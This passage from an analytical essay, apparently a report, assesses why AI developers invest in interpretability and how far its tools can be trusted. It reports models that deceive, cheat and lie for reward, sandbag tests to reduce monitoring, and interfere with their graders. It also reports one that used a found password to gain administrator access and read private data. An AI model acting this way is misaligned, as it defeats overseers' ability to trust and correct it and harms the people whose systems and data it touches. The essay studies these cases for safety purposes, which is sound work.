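Anthropic's history is the best-documented cause. Chris Olah, one of the field's leading researchers, was among its founders. In October 2026, Amodei explained the thinking behind the company's safety work in a long public reply to a critic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. He calls the strategy a "race to the top". The aim is to raise the bar for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and he thinks this works much better if Anthropic is itself at the frontier.

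Interpretability research suits that strategy because competitors can copy it, but the idea that the strategy led Anthropic to fund the research is conjecture. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's list of costly safety decisions includes strict biological safeguards and a delay to Mythos but not interpretability, so Amodei may not regard the research as much of a sacrifice.

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues studied companies' papers and incentives. They suggest that Anthropic's focus on interpretability may reflect its values and history more than incentives that all companies share. They left values out of their own analysis because a general concern about AI risk isn't a reason to prefer one kind of research over another. They note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. That shared concern can't explain why Anthropic wrote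 about two thirds of the three companies' interpretability papers, but Olah's presence there might.

A founder's belief in interpretability doesn't guarantee that the company will invest in it. Musk says he wants to look inside Grok's mind, but the Future of Life Institute found no safety papers from xAI.

### Commercial value

Delaney and colleagues consider three incentives for safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. The third explains much of why every developer uses preference training but only some do interpretability research. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also made models much more helpful, so even a company with no interest in safety had a reason to adopt it. Interpretability would probably also help companies improve their models, by helping them understand those models better, but in 2024 nobody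 could say which improvements would follow.

Alibaba's Qwen-Scope partly supports this. Its direct product benefits, cheaper testing and fewer answers that mix languages, are more definite than those Delaney and colleagues expected.

However, commercial value better explains what kind of interpretability work Alibaba does than why it does any. On the larger model in the language-mixing experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning removed unwanted Chinese nearly as well as the interpretability-based penalty, so a company interested only in the result could have skipped training the dictionaries. DeepSeek and Moonshot could gain as much from such tools as Alibaba, but they have released nothing similar. The researchers may simply have wanted to study Qwen's internals and emphasised the product benefits to justify the cost.

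### Reputation and regulation

Delaney and colleagues expected interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with customers, because most would never notice it. They thought it would impress technical recruits more. Altman's interest in one Goodfire researcher's work is consistent with this, but no company has given recruitment as its reason for funding the research.

Fear of legal liability could discourage developers from investing in interpretability. In discussing experiments on deliberately misaligned models, Delaney and colleagues point out that a company that knows how its product might be unsafe is more likely to lose a negligence case. The same reasoning applies to a company that finds signs of deception in its own model's activations. This explanation is speculative, since no developer has admitted to avoiding interpretability on legal grounds.

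In 2024 regulation looked like a stronger motive. Several governments were considering rules that would require AI systems to explain important decisions, and Delaney and colleagues imagined a government forbidding driverless cars to take account of pedestrians' demographic details. They saw that a company with a lead in interpretability would cope better with such rules, but that its research might also help bring them about. But the laws that California, New York and the European Union have passed for frontier developers do not require interpretability, so they provide little incentive to invest in it or to avoid it.

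Chinese law gives companies more definite priorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, binding national rules influence Chinese developers more than anything else does. The rules require security assessments and also cover records of where training data came from and what a model must refuse to do. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and loss of a licence. A company can use documents and output tests to show that it meets most of these requirements, which may be why Z.ai's safety team concentrates on unsafe content and attempts to bypass safeguards. The laws' effect on interpretability is conjecture, however, and Alibaba built Qwen-Scope while working under the same laws.

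### Computing power and copying

A shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation than it sounds. Delaney and colleagues observe that academics can improve interpretability techniques without access to the largest models, and probes take little compute. Any company that can train a frontier model has enough compute to study a small one. The compute needed to train dictionaries for the largest models might explain why developers have published so few of them, but Meta, which has plenty of money, has not shown that it runs even a probe on Muse.

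Companies may also prefer to let others invent new methods. Suppose a method is worth $b$ to a developer, costs $C$ to invent and costs $c$ to apply to the developer's own models. The inventor gains $b - C - c$, and a company that waits for the published method gains $b - c$. Waiting is easy because so much interpretability research is public. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of mechanistic interpretability, includes worked examples in code that reproduce key findings.

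Alibaba and Meta have both built on interpretability methods that others published. Applying a published method still takes work, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI have not shown that they do this work. The option to copy can explain why a developer doesn't invent its own methods, but not why it would use none at all, unless it thinks they aren't worth the effort of applying.

### What output tests can miss

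Preference training rewards answers that look good, and tests of a model's output can share this weakness. Barez and colleagues argue that neither safety-oriented RLHF nor red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, is robust against a model that deceives its developer. They cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. As Delaney and colleagues summarise it, models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. Because the researchers planted the deception, the experiment doesn't show how often it arises on its own.

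Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe something similar in ordinary training. Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

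Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model knows it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company is also concerned that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers realise, and that they might underperform on a test to improve their chances of release or reduce the monitoring they face. Anthropic can examine activations for signs that a model suspects a test without saying so, but it still isn't sure how common this is, and a developer that has only transcripts knows even less.

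#### Investigating an incident

The argument about incidents is more mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case in August while assembling records for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found no other case as serious.

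A developer without interpretability tools could have found the same four incidents, as long as it had kept the records. But it would be at a disadvantage in working out why the model acted as it did. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. If the model believed the instructions, the main remedy is to set up tests properly. If it noticed that the systems were real and carried on, its training also needs attention. The model's written reasoning may be enough to tell which explanation is right. Where it isn't, evidence from activations could help.

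#### Evidence from artificial tests

Headlines overstate some of the evidence for hidden misbehaviour. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports on a July 2025 critique by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In Anthropic's well-known blackmail experiment, for instance, the researchers repeatedly tried to make models commit blackmail.

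Part of this criticism no longer holds after the incidents of 2026, which affected real computers. But Anthropic found those incidents by searching ordinary transcripts, so they are good evidence that models misbehave and much weaker evidence that someone reading a model's output would miss it. The case for interpretability may depend more on explaining misbehaviour than on finding it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that researchers who provoke misaligned behaviour in stress tests can't fully explain why it emerges or confidently prevent it.

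### "Detection is not prevention"

One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index argued against relying on interpretability as the main technical strategy for safety. The reviewer objected that finding a fault doesn't stop it from causing harm, and that the strategy aims to find only "most" problems, which is how Anthropic worded its 2027 goal. The reviewer also warned that a company that focuses on a model's internals may neglect the circumstances in which people use the model.

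The 2026 incidents support this reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and to two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already detected both faults and described them in earlier system cards, but they still contributed to the incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, one early model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collect more credentials and read a person's private information. Properly isolating the test environment would have prevented this, even without any knowledge of the model's activations.

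Still, a developer can hardly correct a fault it doesn't know about. Interpretability can also help prevent problems when a company can act on what it finds, as Anthropic did with its half-translated training examples and Google does with its misuse probes.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on interpretability as the main defence, but not a reason to reject it as one safeguard among several. Interpretability may also do little about some kinds of harm. A reviewer pointed out that some of the worst harms so far, including users' psychosis and suicide, come from models that are too agreeable. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions may have no secret goal for a probe to find, and its developer can see the problem by reading the conversation.

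### How far to trust the tools

The tools may also be too unreliable to justify much confidence. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They review practical uses of the tools, including editing what a model knows, steering its behaviour and monitoring it. But they say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

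Sparse autoencoders illustrate the problem. Barez and colleagues list several ways they go wrong, including duplicate features and concepts split across several features. They also note that the same training can give a different dictionary of features when it starts from a different random seed. An auditor who relied on one dictionary might therefore miss a feature that another contained.

False confidence is one of the risks that the survey identifies, and a simple calculation shows how it could arise. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a hidden fault and $d$ the probability that a tool detects the fault if it exists. If the tool never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the remaining probability of a fault is

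$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1 - pd}.$$

If the probability $p$ that a model has a fault is 10%, and a tool that catches 90% of faults finds none, the probability falls to 1.1%. In Anthropic's test with a planted motive, its AI auditor succeeded in at most 15% of attempts. If a tool with a 15% success rate found nothing, the probability would fall only to 8.6%. A developer that had the weaker tool but thought it had the stronger one would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost eight.

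The calculation also partly answers the objection, since 8.6% is still better than 10%. Even a weak tool adds some information if it can catch faults that behavioural tests miss. But part of the objection stands, because developers don't know $d$ for the faults that matter. They can measure it on planted faults, but Wen and colleagues' results suggest that success on those may not carry over to accidental ones. Until developers have a better estimate, a clean result from an interpretability tool should reassure them only slightly.

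### METR's review of Anthropic

Interpretability may make little difference to catastrophic risk for now. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

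If limited capabilities keep the risk low, a developer with equally limited models gets the same protection without studying how they work internally. This is a problem for the view that Anthropic's research has already made it safer than its competitors in this respect.

The review was fairly brief, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication. The veto power is also less of a concern because the review was not flattering.

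The protection that comes from models' weaknesses disappears as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on far more private data, agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had crossed their early warning threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR also estimated that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. If it is right, developers may not have long before they lose this protection. Amodei expected a complete "MRI for AI" to take five to ten years, so a company that waits until its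 models are dangerous would be starting much too late.

METR's conclusion about July still holds. Interpretability was not the main reason the risk was low, and the case for investing in it depends largely on what later models may be able to do.

### What spreads between companies

Amodei's "race to the top" depends on other companies adopting what Anthropic publishes. If they do, uneven spending on research need not lead to uneven safety, because a company that copied all the useful methods and applied them carefully could be as safe as the one that invented them.

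Interpretability methods spread more easily than finished tools, because a company has to train most of the tools again for its own models. Copying a method can also be slow. Cunningham and colleagues described sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023, and Alibaba released its own set, Qwen-Scope, in April 2026.

People can also misuse published methods. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. For example, someone with a model's weights might find the features behind its refusals and suppress them.

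A developer's record of inventing methods is therefore a poor guide to its safety. It matters more whether the developer applies good methods to its own models, whoever invented them.

### A safer developer and a safe one

Other things being equal, a developer that does no interpretability is less safe than one that does some, because it gives up a source of evidence about its models. At present the difference is probably small, and good or bad practice elsewhere could easily outweigh it. A developer that isolates its test environments and reads its transcripts carefully might have fewer accidents than one with an excellent interpretability team and a misconfigured server. The public record of accidents can't settle the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported serious incidents, but they also disclose more than most developers, and a company that reports fewer may not have looked as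 hard.

A developer that does a lot of interpretability isn't necessarily safe. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing for a planned share offering that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour. It also said that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems that grade and oversee them. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, but Anthropic described these attempts as events that had already happened.

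Companies that invest in interpretability can also pose greater danger. Several reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company with the best tools for inspecting models may also be building the models that most need inspection. If Delaney and colleagues are right that understanding models makes them easier to improve, some interpretability research will speed up that race.

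Mowshowitz thinks the best available developer can still fall short. He finds Anthropic's approach promising if AI safety is hard but solvable with its methods, and mainly requires competence and care. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.
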